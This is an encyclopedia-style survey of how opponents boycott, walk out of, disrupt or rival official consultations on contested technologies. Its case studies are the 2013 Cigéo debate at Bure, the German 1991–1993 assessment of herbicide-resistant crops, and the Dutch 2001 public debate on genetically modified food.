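# Boycotts and disruption of official consultations on emerging technology

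## Official consultations and the ways opponents refuse them

An official consultation is any process in which a public body asks citizens or organised groups for their views before making a decision. Governments often hold consultations on contested technologies, including genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, nuclear power and, recently, artificial intelligence. Some opponents refuse to take part by staying away, leaving partway through, stopping the meetings or setting up their own process.

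On 23 May 2013, opponents of Cigéo, a planned repository for radioactive waste 500 metres underground, disrupted the first of fourteen public meetings on the project. About 400 people filled the village hall of Bure, in north-eastern France. According to the official transcript, the Commission particulière du débat public's *Réunion publique de Bure* (2013), the mayor opened the meeting at 18:59. Claude Bernet, who chaired the commission, then tried to explain the rules, but people in the hall shouted over him and chanted for a referendum and against a "faux débat" (sham debate). One of them said that local people could say whatever they liked but had no power to decide, and that they wanted that power. Bernet cancelled the meeting at 19:17, to applause.

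Such refusals might change a government's decision, change how it consults the next time, or reduce the public's trust in it. Public bodies that plan citizens' assemblies and consultations on advanced AI have reason to want to know whether refusals have these effects, since their critics can refuse in the same ways.

### Four kinds of official consultation

Official consultations differ in who chooses the participants, who sets the question and what response the sponsoring public body must give.

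In a **written consultation** a ministry or agency publishes a proposal with questions, and anyone may choose to answer. The OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, warns that such open calls draw disproportionately on people who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban. The sponsor also writes the questions, and their wording can strongly affect the result. In 2012 the London borough of Haringey asked residents how it should share out a cut in council tax relief after central government had reduced the funding. Its document mentioned no other way to fill the gap, such as a higher council tax, and only about 20 of the 1,287 responses brought one up. Residents could comment on how to make the cut, but hardly on whether to make it. Disputes over technology are often about whether a technology or project should go ahead at all, and opponents who care mainly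 about that question have little use for a consultation on the details.

British law and government guidance set standards for how a sponsor consults, but they don't oblige it to do what respondents want. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson's main judgment adopted four requirements from an earlier case. An authority with a duty to consult must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. Guidance for British ministries goes further on some points. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation principles* (2012) commits the government to consult only on issues that are "genuinely undecided". Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, a department should publish its response within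 twelve weeks or explain the delay, and should state how many responses it received and how they informed the policy.

A **public meeting** is open to anyone who can get to the hall, and the sponsor usually sets the agenda. The OECD recommends the format for passing on information and testing first reactions, but does not expect it to produce representative or well-informed judgements. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation*, a meeting that only invites comments will mostly attract people with a complaint because of how officials have designed it.

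France has an unusually elaborate system of official consultation. The Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), an independent state body, organises public debates on large projects and policies, and appoints a special commission for each debate, like the one Bernet chaired. The developer writes the main file, while the CNDP checks that it is complete and gives no opinion on the project. By law the debate must cover the principle of the project as well as its details, so whether it should go ahead at all is formally open to discussion. But the developer makes the final decision and must explain which of the public's views it accepts, which it rejects and why, as the CNDP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2025) sets out. This division of roles accounts for part of the anger at Bure, where the crowd demanded a power to decide that the commission could not give.

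The members of a **stakeholder dialogue** represent organisations, such as firms, unions or environmental groups. The sponsor picks the organisations and usually defines the topic, which the German sociologist Peter Wehling thinks is often defined too narrowly. According to his *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* (2012), sponsors invite an environmental group to speak about environmental risks, and often regard it as overstepping when it asks what the technology is good for or whether there are alternatives. The question of whether to pursue the technology at all can therefore go undiscussed, even if nobody forbids it. The OECD wants a clear link to decision making, but the format doesn't require the sponsor to respond in any particular way, and members depend largely on what the sponsor promised when it invited them.

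A **citizens' assembly** is a group of residents chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations. Smaller versions are called citizens' juries, panels or conferences. Under the OECD's recommended procedure, the organiser sends 2,000 to 30,000 invitations to a random sample of the population, then draws members from those who volunteer so that the group matches the population in age, gender, place of residence and socio-economic position. The sponsor normally sets the question and is expected to respond directly to the members' recommendations. Members are still partly self-selected, because people who distrust the sponsor can ignore the invitation. A group that matches the census in age and income may therefore contain too few of these people, unless the organiser also balances it by opinion.

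The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* tells public authorities to involve citizens only if the authorities can still act on the advice and have not already made the decision. This condition applies to all of these formats. At Bure, people in the hall accused the commission of failing to meet it, and one of them said the project was already decided.

### Boycott, walkout, disruption and counter-consultation

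Refusal is the common name for four kinds of act, and the Cigéo debate supplies examples of three.

A **boycott** is an announced refusal to take part from the start. Six months before the Bure meeting, 44 associations asked the French president to postpone the debate until parliament had passed a law on the country's energy transition. They argued that a debate on nuclear waste should follow the debate on the future of nuclear power, and that they did not have enough people to follow both at once. The *Compte rendu du débat public* (2014), the official report by the Commission particulière du débat public, records that they also said they intended to boycott the debate. Announcing the refusal matters because people who silently ignore a consultation may be content, busy or unaware of it, and the sponsor can interpret their silence however it likes.

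A **walkout** means leaving a consultation after joining it. In November 2013 Benjamin Dessus, president of the association Global Chance, joined an online session on Cigéo's costs. He left after a few minutes because the file still lacked the updated figures that the CNDP had requested nine months earlier, and Bernet continued the session without him.

**Disruption** is action that prevents a meeting from being held or finished. It needs far fewer people than an effective boycott. At Bure, the Commission particulière du débat public counted about thirty opponents of the debate inside the hall and about a hundred outside. Disruption also deprives other attendees of the chance to ask questions or speak against the project.

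In a **counter-consultation**, people who reject the official process organise a rival one, for instance with their own hearings or call for submissions. Wehling's category of "uninvited" participation is much wider. It includes patient associations that fund research into rare diseases, which need not have rejected any official process. The referendum that the crowd at Bure demanded would not have been a counter-consultation, because the state would have held it.

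Going to court differs from boycotting or disrupting a consultation. A claimant asks a judge to enforce the consultation's rules, and so treats a properly run consultation as worth having, at least for the purposes of the case. A successful challenge may change little. In the Haringey case, two lower courts rejected the challenge before the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful. By then the cut had been in effect for a year and a half, and the judges declined to order a new consultation because they considered that disproportionate.

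Critics can also take part under protest. ACRO, an association that monitors radioactivity in western France, submitted a paper to the Cigéo debate that attacked the commission for putting only official documents on its website. The commission quoted the objection in its report. However, taking part under protest still lets a sponsor count the critic among the participants.

### Why an absence harms some consultations more than others

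A boycott barely interferes with a written consultation, because the sponsor counts the responses that arrive, but it can do more to disrupt a public meeting. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Notes à l’intention des opposants à l’enfouissement des déchets nucléaires* attributes the cancellation of two meetings in 2005, in Cherbourg and Paris, to a boycott by six environmental associations. Pièces et main d'œuvre, French critics of technology, call the CNDP's events "pseudo-débats".

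Stakeholder dialogues are the most vulnerable to a boycott because they depend on who takes part. If the environmental groups leave a dialogue on modified crops, the remaining companies and ministries can still reach an agreement, but they had little need of a dialogue to do so. The sponsor cannot easily replace the groups that left, because a substitute organisation does not speak for their members. The CNDP had this problem two weeks after Bure, when it invited politicians, unions, associations and state officials to a round table to restore contact. Some of those who came opposed Cigéo and some favoured it, but all of them already supported holding the debate, and the people with whom the CNDP had lost contact stayed away.

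A citizens' assembly can keep all its members even if every interest group leaves, because the members are chosen by lottery. *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks 2002) identifies two other roles for organised opponents: they give the members information and perspectives, and their presence makes the process legitimate to others. Carolyn Hendriks, an Australian political scientist, had seen both roles strained in Sydney in February 2001, when eleven randomly selected citizens met for three days to consider a compulsory deposit on drink containers.

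The beverage and packaging industries opposed the deposit. They attended preparatory meetings, called the jury biased and pointless, lobbied the state's premier and environment minister, and withdrew a week before it began. This left the organisers with only one side of the argument, so they barred the groups that were still willing to appear and asked officials and academics to present the various positions instead. The jury still delivered its recommendations, and an independent evaluator judged the process a success, but the jurors were frustrated that they could not question the interest groups directly. The industry's fear of a hostile panel proved exaggerated. Several jurors were business people, and the panel took commercial concerns into account without hearing from the companies.

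This was one small jury, on bottles rather than a new technology, and Hendriks managed the research programme it belonged to. Still, the mechanism seems general. A boycotted assembly can still finish its work but miss the best-informed version of one side's case, which gives outsiders a reason to call the result lopsided. The case also shows that companies, not only protest groups, refuse to take part. Hendriks (2006), in *When the forum meets interest politics*, later compared four citizen forums and found responses ranging from cooperation to "disruptive disengagement". Groups were most likely to support a forum when the political context gave them a strategic reason to argue in public.

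### Three effects, and the problem of cause

A refusal can affect the decision, the procedure and perceived legitimacy, and these effects need not move together.

Opponents' refusal can affect the **decision**, if the government or developer abandons, delays or alters the project, or attaches new conditions to it. It can also affect the **procedure**, if the sponsor cancels meetings, changes the format or the question, or consults differently later. After opponents blocked the Bure meeting and a second one, the CNDP extended the Cigéo debate by two months, moved much of it online and added a citizens' conference of about twenty people, who were to answer the "whether" question directly. A procedure can change this much and still count as complete. French law required a public debate before the developer could apply for a licence, and at a later hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower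 house of parliament, a speaker questioned whether anyone could say that this one had really taken place.

**Perceived legitimacy** is how far people believe a process or decision deserves acceptance, and surveys can measure it. In mid-June 2013 a polling firm questioned 600 residents of the two departments around Bure for the CNDP. The debate was useful according to 68%, but only 47% thought it would lead the authorities to take the public's opinions into account, while 49% thought it would not. A single survey cannot show whether the blocked meeting caused these doubts or whether existing doubts helped draw people to the meeting.

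It is even harder to establish what caused a decision. In 2014 Andra, the French agency for radioactive waste and the developer of Cigéo, promised a pilot phase before full operation. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Commission nationale du déni du public*, the CNDP was pleased that Andra had heeded the debate and the citizens' conference, which had asked for a slower timetable. But the nuclear safety regulator had also criticised the timetable, in an opinion made public the day before the Bure meeting. Le Hir (2013) reported in *Déchets radioactifs* that the regulator had warned that the single year planned between building a test cell and starting operation might be too short. The protesters can also claim some influence, since the CNDP announced the citizens' conference only after they had blocked its meetings. The consultation, the regulator and the protests may all have contributed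 to Andra's decision.

A technology that divides the public is likely to produce cautious regulators, nervous ministers and boycotts at about the same time, so a policy change will often follow a boycott that had no influence on it. Wehling describes the spread of official consultation itself as partly a political reaction to earlier mass protests against nuclear energy and agricultural biotechnology. More convincing evidence of influence would be a decision-maker who cited the boycott as a reason at the time, or a similar consultation that nobody boycotted and that ended differently. Effects on procedure are easier to establish, because organisers who change a format usually explain why.

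The cases come from Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, France, South Korea and Canada. They were chosen because organisers, opponents or researchers left enough of a record to reconstruct who refused, on what grounds and what happened next. This selection favours conflict and under-represents consultations that ran quietly. Since 1997 the CNDP alone has organised 120 public debates and overseen 579 concertations, a lighter procedure that the developer runs under an independent guarantor. The cases therefore cannot show how often opponents refuse. They probably also make refusal look more powerful than it is, because a boycott that nobody noticed leaves little to study.

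## Germany 1991–1993: environmental groups leave an assessment of modified crops

Between February 1991 and June 1993 the Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin (WZB), a social science research centre, brought fifty to sixty people together to assess crops genetically modified to survive weedkillers. The WZB ran this technology assessment, a study of a new technology's likely consequences, as a stakeholder dialogue. The environmental groups walked out at the start of the final conference. Organisers and critics agree on most of the events but not on why the groups left.

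Nonselective herbicides kill nearly all plants, including crops, so most farmers had little use for them. A crop with an added resistance gene survives the spraying. Companies promised milder chemicals in smaller amounts. Bernhard Gill writes in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1993) that environmental groups expected more spraying, ecological damage from the plants themselves, and farmers who depended even more on the chemical industry. Gill was a party to the dispute and had presented the objections of the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a campaign group against genetic engineering, at the opening conference.

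### Who took part, and who set the question

The federal research ministry paid about 1.6 million marks for the process. Professors Wolfgang van den Daele (a sociologist at the WZB), Alfred Pühler (a geneticist) and Herbert Sukopp (an ecologist) initiated it. Their summary report, *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (1997), lists 48 participants at the first conference. Twenty came from research institutions, eleven from environmental, consumer and organic-farming organisations and their allied institutes, ten from industry and seven from government agencies.

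Both sides were reluctant to join. Industry feared being scolded in public, and the environmental groups feared that taking part would weaken their protest and give the technology legitimacy. Most joined anyway, perhaps because refusing risked leaving the discussion to their opponents. Gill writes that the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk withdrew fairly soon, but van den Daele and colleagues write that it declined to take part because the process did not fit its aim of mobilising the public. They add that the group described its decision as a division of labour among critics, not a rejection of the whole exercise.

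The organisers commissioned 18 expert reports, two "commented reports" and 18 commentaries. About 30% of the 405,000 marks in fees went to scientists from the environmental groups or allied institutes. The share was 45% if it includes university scientists whom WZB staff rated as critics. The Öko-Institut in Freiburg, the best-known scientific critic of genetic engineering in Germany, wrote the main report on risks. The critics therefore had a fair share of the paid research, though many attended the meetings unpaid.

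The environmental groups had less control over the question being assessed. The organisers asked what would follow from growing herbicide-resistant crops. At the first conference the groups wanted to start from the farmer's problem with weeds and compare all the ways of controlling them, including organic farming. That approach would have made the need for the new crops a central question. The organisers replied that it would at least double the work and that the questions about risk would remain in any case. As a concession they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming. Thirteen of the twenty reports dealt with the risks of the plants or the herbicides. The groups accepted this for the time being, but the dispute resumed shortly before the final conference.

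A committee of six made the strategic decisions unanimously. It consisted of the three organisers and one member each for the regulators, industry, and the environmental and consumer organisations. The environmental side therefore had a veto, but it also shared responsibility for the decisions, which made later complaints about them harder to press.

### One objection in thirty-two steps

Participants agreed to establish the facts before judging whether a risk was acceptable. A critic who suspected a danger had to state it as a claim that evidence could support or refute. The others then asked whether the same danger arose in conventional plant breeding. If it did, they did not count it as a special risk of genetic engineering. This comparison seems to have come less from a formal rule than from the main question of the discussions, whether modified plants carry risks that other new plants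 do not.

WZB staff arranged the most contested debates as numbered sequences of claims and replies. The organisers drafted conclusions from these sequences and asked participants to accept each one or say exactly where it went wrong.

One of these debates began when the Öko-Institut objected that engineers could not control where an inserted gene landed in a plant's DNA, so it might disrupt the genes around it and cause unexpected side effects. Geneticists answered that plants already contain transposons, stretches of DNA that move by themselves and cause the same kind of disruption. The Öko-Institut held that the two were not comparable. The staff's reconstruction of the argument that followed has 32 steps.

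Several of the proposed differences turned out to be beside the point:

- The critics said that natural insertions seldom produce a new plant, whereas farmers would grow modified crops in large quantities. The reply was that breeders had used transposons too, and that farmers grew the results, such as sweet maize, on a similar scale.
- The critics said that an inserted gene carries information new to the plant. This matters for what the gene produces, came the answer, but not for how its insertion disturbs the neighbouring genes.

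A transposon can leave the place where it landed, while an inserted gene stays. This difference affects disruption, but it counted against the critics' argument, because a departing transposon often leaves changes behind and then causes more at its next site.

The other difference was location. If plants directed transposons to particular places, natural insertion would be more orderly than artificial insertion. The critics cited earlier studies that suggested this, but their opponents replied that the researchers had since withdrawn the idea. The critics also cited a 1991 publication by the scientist Fedoroff, which concerned only how often transposons move. The organisers offered to ask Fedoroff directly, but the Öko-Institut did not take up the offer.

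The organisers concluded that neither evidence nor theory showed that inserted genes disturb their surroundings more than transposons do, or in a different way. Critics at the final conference accepted this "as far as we know today". The Öko-Institut had left by then, so these critics must have been the ones from universities and government agencies who stayed.

The procedure worked well on this point. People at a public meeting or in a television debate would probably not have followed a technical claim through so many replies. But the result covers only one mechanism, and the organisers concluded much more broadly from the assessment as a whole that there was no evidence of any risk specific to genetic engineering as a method.

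Gill (1996), in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte*, conceded that the critics could not show the method of transfer to be especially dangerous, but objected that this was the wrong thing to look for. Researchers had found that soybeans with a gene from the Brazil nut could provoke nut allergies. They knew to test for this because nuts are a familiar allergen, but they would have no such clue with a gene from an organism that people have never eaten. Genetic engineering makes new traits of this kind easier and cheaper to produce, so in Gill's view it raises the practical risk even if inserting the gene is itself harmless. The organisers discussed allergies and acknowledged that tests could detect only known ones, but they attributed the danger to the particular gene, not to the technique.

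René von Schomberg, who belonged to neither camp, questioned the comparison itself. He had worked on an EU-funded study of how regulators handled releases of modified organisms. In *Democratising the Policy Process on the Environmental Release of Genetically Modified Organisms*, he accepted that such a process could reach provisional agreement on a single case. He denied that it could support a general finding of "no special risks", because nobody could yet predict the long-term effects of thousands of releases together. He also pointed out that conventional agriculture is only one possible standard. Danish authorities, for example, used sustainable development. A hazard that conventional crops share looks unremarkable to someone who accepts conventional farming, but much less so to someone who wants to replace it.

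### The walkout of June 1993

The environmental groups announced their departure in a press release that declared the participatory assessment a failure. Van den Daele and colleagues record four main reasons:

- Unpaid work on the assessment took up too much of the groups' resources.
- Companies and scientists in the process had applied to release herbicide-resistant plants without telling the other participants.
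- The groups had too much material and too little time to check the draft conclusions.
- The WZB staff had too much influence, and the groups doubted that the summaries were fair.

The groups had earlier raised the narrow question and the fear of legitimising the technology, but neither is on this list. Gill returns to the fear in a more specific form. He describes the drafts for the final conference as a stack of paper about 20 centimetres high, part of which arrived incomplete and at the last minute. He argues that one-sided summaries could have passed largely unchecked as the joint result of everyone present.

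The organisers admitted that whoever drafts the conclusions has some power over them, but they saw no other way for fifty people to reach conclusions. Participants could still object at the conference or in writing afterwards.

They called the complaint about field trials "a serious one". About a year earlier, a participating company had planned to apply for a trial of modified sugar beet. Most participants thought this would jeopardise the process, but a veto prevented the committee from taking a formal position. The company agreed to wait until after the final conference, which was then delayed by half a year. Gill adds that representatives of the chemical company Hoechst and some of the scientists planned to release modified rapeseed and maize in Bavaria, but never mentioned this during the discussions. The organisers thought a moratorium unrealistic because no company would join an assessment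 that obliged it to stop work for years. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the companies could not at least have announced their plans.

The groups offered to stay if they were given about 20% of the final report for a dissenting opinion and 50,000 marks to prepare it. The organisers said that the money had run out and that the committee had decided early on not to append dissenting opinions to the report without comment. Gill writes that the organisers eventually agreed to a minority statement and that the talks failed over the additional funds. The disputed sum was about 3% of the budget, and paying it would have been a cheap way to find out whether the groups were willing to defend their position in writing.

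### Two explanations of the exit

Van den Daele's *Risk prevention and the political control of genetic engineering* describes how the environmental groups' argument changed during the assessment. They began with recognisable risks, turned to unknown ones, and then demanded that the developers prove safety. When others objected that no innovation could pass such a test, the groups argued that society should admit only technologies it needs. Van den Daele inferred that the real conflict was over democratic control of innovation. He thought the groups could hardly say so in public, because they had mobilised people with warnings about risk. A government looks irresponsible if it ignores a danger, but it can simply outvote critics who want different social goals. In his account, the groups therefore left before they had to accept the conclusions or refute them.

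Gill starts from the same shift and blames the assessment's design. German law allowed the state to ban a technology because it was harmful, but not because it was unnecessary. Opponents therefore had to present their objections to industrial farming as suspected risks, and each one required more research than small organisations could follow. The participants hardly examined the need for the crops or alternative ways of farming. They discussed political questions only at the very end, and Gill found that discussion no better than pub talk.

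Some of the evidence favours van den Daele. The groups left just when they would have had to respond to the conclusions. According to the organisers, the Öko-Institut did not raise its original claim about transposons again when it saw the final drafts, but kept making it in public. Gill himself wrote in 1996 that the groups left because they could not support the results the conference was due to adopt. They also walked out of the one conference the organisers had set aside for political questions.

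However, the critics were dissatisfied before the results came out. In February 1991, before anyone had written a report, they objected that the question was too narrow. In autumn 1992 they complained that WZB researchers had given a sociology congress a one-sided account of the process. In Gill's small survey in early 1993, most of the groups' representatives said they would think harder before joining anything similar. Van den Daele's account of their motives, by contrast, is conjecture, as he signals with words like "apparently".

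The organisers also conceded much of the criticism of the design. They described the choice between forms of agriculture as in many ways the real core of the disagreement, and admitted that their programme had contributed to the neglect of political questions. Gill reports that at the final conference van den Daele called the groups' fundamental criticism of genetic engineering a political catastrophe and said he had wanted to talk them out of "senseless resistance". If Gill's report is accurate, the groups had good reason to doubt van den Daele's neutrality, although they had decided to leave before he said this.

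The two explanations have more in common than the two men suggest. Both men thought that the argument about risk stood in for a dispute about what kind of farming Germany should have, and that the groups left partly to avoid being tied to a shared result. They disagreed about whether the groups should have accepted that result. The groups probably should have accepted it on transposons, but they had much less reason to accept it on whether Germany should grow these crops, because the assessment had barely investigated the alternatives. The evidence does not show how much each reason for leaving mattered, and the eight or so organisations may not all have had the same one.

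### What became of the findings

The final conference went ahead without the groups, and they never endorsed its conclusions. The full report, *Grüne Gentechnik im Widerstreit* by van den Daele, Pühler and colleagues, appeared in 1996 and, according to Gill, drew little public response. He had predicted this in 1993 because nobody had tied the assessment to a decision by the research ministry, the companies or the licensing authorities.

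German authorities approved field trials of herbicide-resistant rapeseed and maize in 1994, but the companies had been pursuing such trials regardless of the assessment. The research ministry decided not to fund development of these crops, and the organisers thought public criticism was probably the reason. No German decision is known to have been based on the assessment's findings.

Policy later went against them. Van den Daele and Broer (2021), in *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa*, maintained that decades of safety research had revealed no risk specific to the method. Yet the EU had repeatedly tightened its approval rules. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's strict law on genetic engineering, citing both the public controversy and unsettled scientific questions. Since 2015 an EU directive has allowed member states to ban the cultivation of approved crops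 for reasons other than safety, including agricultural policy and socio-economic effects. The kind of argument that the assessment had sidelined thus became a legal ground for a ban. By 2021 commercial cultivation of modified crops had almost disappeared from the EU outside Spain.

The walkout did little to bring this about. Van den Daele and Inge Broer, a geneticist who had also taken part in the assessment, attribute the outcome to campaigns by Greenpeace and others, supermarkets' refusal to stock the products, and support from nearly all political parties. At most, the groups denied the companies a favourable report signed by their opponents. Even such a report might not have mattered much, since European governments ignored prominent scientific organisations when they later called for looser rules.

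The episode made some environmentalists more willing to refuse to take part. In April 1993, two months before the walkout, Joachim Spangenberg of the environmental association BUND, a known supporter of dialogue, urged the associations to turn down the part in every marginal decision that they had always demanded. Gill took up the idea after the walkout. He suggested that the groups could either divide the work, with some joining dialogues while others mobilised the public, or jointly boycott such processes until organisers accepted minimum procedural standards.

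## Modified food: dialogues that critics left in the Netherlands and Britain

In 2001 the Dutch government set up a public debate on genetically modified food. Fifteen environmental and development organisations withdrew partway through, and the debate went on without them. In 2010 two steering group members resigned from a British dialogue on the same subject, and a minister ended it within four months. Unlike the German assessment of modified crops, both processes were meant mainly for ordinary citizens, so in principle neither needed organised critics.

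### A Dutch debate about conditions

The cabinet gave the task to a temporary committee of nine, chaired by Jan Terlouw, a senator and former minister of economic affairs. The other members included a conservationist, a novelist and a former head of Gist-Brocades, a producer of yeast and enzymes. The committee had a year and a budget of at most ten million guilders, about 4.5 million euros.

*Eten en Genen* ("Food and Genes", 2002), the report of the Tijdelijke commissie biotechnologie en voedsel, sets out the committee's mandate. In January 2001 the agriculture minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament that the public should help consider "whether and when" biotechnology was being applied with care, and that the cabinet did not aim to promote acceptance of modified food. The committee's formal mandate was to spread information, let people discuss the use of biotechnology in food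 and the limits to set on it, and report by 1 February 2002.

In practice, the debate was mostly about conditions. The Biotechnology and Development Monitor's *Southern Voices*, an account of an online debate held at the committee's request, gives the central question as "Under what circumstances are genetically modified organisms acceptable to consumers?" People could answer "under none", but the wording did little to encourage that answer.

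The timing made the question look even more settled. The cabinet had published its policy paper on biotechnology in September 2000, before consulting the public, and consumer organisations complained about the order. The lower house of parliament then planned to take its position on the paper before the committee had reported. The committee protested, and the house postponed its judgement to January 2002.

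### Who took part

A polling firm recruited about 150 people, who met in six age groups for two evenings each. The firm chose them partly by their attitude to biotechnology, so that the panel included opponents, supporters and undecided people. This gave the panel some protection when critical organisations later withdrew, because critical citizens had their own seats.

The committee also wrote to more than 320 associations and 2,400 school sites, offering them a box of discussion material. About 80 associations and nearly 200 schools organised something. The committee estimated that about 2,000 adults and at least 10,000 pupils took part. To reach the wider public, it distributed more than two million brochures through a supermarket chain and placed newspaper advertisements with questions, which drew over 26,000 replies.

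Much of the discussion focused on nine examples. Some existed, such as maize that tolerates a weedkiller. Others were in development, such as a potato resistant to blight, and three were fictional, including a cow immune to BSE ("mad cow disease").

More than 500 people joined the online debate on developing countries. According to the Biotechnology and Development Monitor, 40% of them came from Africa, Asia and South America and another 40% from Europe. They chose their own topics within four broad areas, and patents attracted the most attention. Many worried that patents would stop farmers from saving seed for the next season.

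### Why fifteen organisations withdrew

When officials consulted interested organisations in 2000, all of them, including the critics, supported a debate in principle and wanted to take part. But they had in mind an eighteen-month debate with sustainable food production as its main theme and a larger role for organisations like themselves. The cabinet then ordered a shorter debate aimed at the general public.

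Twelve organisations wrote to the committee in May 2001. They included Greenpeace, the environmental association Milieudefensie, the animal protection society Dierenbescherming and the development organisation Novib. They had four main complaints:

- The debate should also ask whether to use biotechnology in food at all.
- It offered organisations and interested citizens too few open events to join.
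- The committee's video, *Smaakt biotech naar meer?*, was one-sided propaganda for biotechnology.
- The nine examples (seven at the time) started from biotechnological solutions instead of the main problems in food production, and they advertised benefits that did not exist.

The committee made several concessions. It revised the video, published contributions unedited on its website and held open debates in about eight cities. It also added an example about seed that farmers cannot resow, because critics had said that the power of seed companies was missing. It conceded less on the main question, replying that modified crops were already in use around the world and that the debate did cover whether people wanted them. Terlouw told the organisations that the public might set conditions so strict that hardly anything would be possible.

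The organisations went on to ask the committee to withdraw even the revised video and to open the meetings of the 150 citizens to the press. The committee refused both requests. On 28 September the organisations, by now fifteen, announced that they had lost confidence in the committee.

The request about the press was probably the weaker of the two. The committee wanted participants to speak freely, published reports of the meetings and offered the organisations places as observers. Niaba, the biotechnology industry's association, accepted places, but the fifteen did not.

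There is little evidence on whether the video was biased. Greenpeace had commissioned two focus groups on the original version, and most participants did not find it predominantly subjective. Researchers at the University of Twente later compared people who had watched the revised version with people who had not. They found no clear effect on attitudes but thought that larger groups might well have shown one, so their test does not rule out bias. Niaba considered the committee's information too negative.

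The critics had a better case about the question the debate posed. The committee said it was factually incorrect that the debate left out the "whether" question. In a narrow sense the committee was right, since the response forms asked whether development might continue. It also argued that a public debate should bring out people's arguments and not count votes, but the organisations had not asked for a referendum. They wanted the debate to begin with a problem, such as vitamin A deficiency, and compare modified crops with other remedies. The committee did list alternatives for each example, but the modified product always came first.

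The Twente researchers, who also evaluated the debate as a whole, found that opponents could argue competently on every issue and concluded that the organisations had left mainly because of the rules. Van den Daele explained the German walkout differently, saying that the groups left to escape an argument they were losing. The Twente evaluators were not complete outsiders, however. A member of Terlouw's committee was a professor of communication at Twente, and the university's institute for communication research led the evaluation, with researchers from other universities taking part.

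### A rival conference

On 29 October the fifteen organisations held a conference in The Hague called *De Keerzijde van Gentechnologie*, roughly "the other side of gene technology". They heard experts from developing countries and concluded that the world did not need modified crops to feed itself. They called on the Netherlands to join the European countries that were blocking new approvals, to reconsider the field trials and commercial cultivation it had already allowed, and to stop patents on plants and animals.

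This was a counter-consultation only in a loose sense. It competed with the official debate for attention, but the organisations gathered expert testimony for a position they already held and did not canvass the public. The official online debate had also given people from developing countries a say, and the views expressed there were less uniform. The Tijdelijke commissie biotechnologie en voedsel observed that participants' opinions depended more on the kind of organisation they belonged to than on whether they came from the North or the South. Campaigners from the North and South tended to agree with each other, as did scientists in the same field.

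The withdrawal affected press coverage of the debate. According to the Twente evaluation, unpaid coverage dealt mostly with the conflict over the rules and neglected most of the nine examples. The effect on the public is less clear. The share of survey respondents who answered "don't know" when asked to judge the committee's work rose from 26% in June to 49% in November. The evaluators suggested that the conflict had made people doubt the committee's intentions. But only 2% said the withdrawal was what had struck them most about the debate, while 39% said it was how little they had heard of it. Most people who knew of the debate had come across it in the supermarket, and a brochure gives little basis for judging a committee. Most of the increase therefore seems more likely to be due to ignorance than distrust.

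### Results that depended on who was asked

The committee obtained very different answers by different routes.

| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| The panel of 150, after two evenings | About 75% said development could continue in general, under strict conditions |
| Pupils, after a debate at school | About 80% said it could continue in general |
| Members of associations, after their own debate | About 66% said it could continue in general |
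| Nearly 1,300 people in representative surveys | 43% were more against further development than for it, 26% more for it |
| Newspaper readers who replied to an advertisement | 69% considered biotechnology in food undesirable |

The questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The committee explicitly rejected reading them as evidence that discussion makes people favourable. In its view, people who knew more became clearer about their conditions for accepting modified food but did not judge it more positively. Answers about particular products support this view to some extent. Averaged over the nine examples, 16% of respondents from schools and associations accepted a product without reservation, 48% attached conditions and 36% rejected it outright.

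The citizens also raised much of what the absent organisations had wanted to discuss. In nearly every panel meeting, people asked what a modified product was good for and whether there was another way to get the same result. Most saw no point in a BSE-proof cow, for instance, because farmers could stop feeding animal meal to cattle. The committee concluded that the public wanted a thorough assessment of usefulness and necessity, and noted that existing approval policy considered neither.

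In several of its 19 recommendations, the committee came close to the critics' position. It recommended that approval procedures assess need and that nobody modify animals for food if alternatives existed. It also thought that growing modified crops would in many cases be impossible in the Netherlands, because farms and natural areas were too close together to protect unmodified crops and wild plants. However, it did not propose a moratorium and knew of no evidence in the medical literature that justified the public's fears about food safety.

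The recommendations do not show that the citizens' debate worked equally well without the organisations, because the committee had read the organisations' papers and consulted scientists, and it stated that its recommendations did not follow one-to-one from the debate. The citizens also had little control over the expert evidence. At the public hearing on 8 October, committee members questioned the experts while the panel listened. The Twente researchers pointed out that citizens' panels in earlier debates had asked such questions themselves. Critical organisations might have pressed for the panel to do the same had they stayed.

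### What parliament and the cabinet made of it

On 21 January 2002, twelve days after the report came out, a committee of the lower house of parliament discussed biotechnology with five ministers. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2002), the official transcript, shows that speakers for the two largest parties treated the result as valid. Both parties belonged to the governing coalition, which had commissioned the debate.

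Feenstra of the Labour party even saw an advantage in how the committee had worked. He said it had gone beyond the predictable circle of declared supporters and opponents and found out what mattered to ordinary people. He called it very fair that the report also set out the views of the organisations that had withdrawn. The critics were therefore still largely heard, but their withdrawal gave Labour no reason to discount the result. Feenstra used the findings to argue for an assessment of usefulness and necessity, which the critics had also wanted. He asked whether the committee was jumping to conclusions in saying that many crops could not be grown in the country, and preferred to let a strict approval procedure decide case by case.

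Udo, who spoke for the liberal VVD, also praised the committee, but he concluded that a majority did not oppose further use of biotechnology in food and that the government should pursue its opportunities. He said some people saw the report as a plea for biotechnology and others as a rejection, and asked the cabinet whether the glass was half full or half empty. Both readings were possible because the public had largely set conditions for accepting the technology, so supporters could stress the acceptance and sceptics the extent of the conditions.

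The cabinet had already responded, too hastily in Feenstra's opinion. Its first reaction, as members of parliament described it, took up some of the recommendations and weakened others:

- The committee wanted a fully independent food authority. On the Friday before the meeting, the cabinet decided to place the new national authority under the health ministry.
- The committee wanted mandatory monitoring of new foods for health effects after they reached the market. The cabinet said only that it could require monitoring, and that workable methods did not yet exist.
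- The cabinet promised to guarantee consumers' freedom of choice, but left the supply of unmodified food mainly to the market.
- It offered extra money for public information and dialogue.
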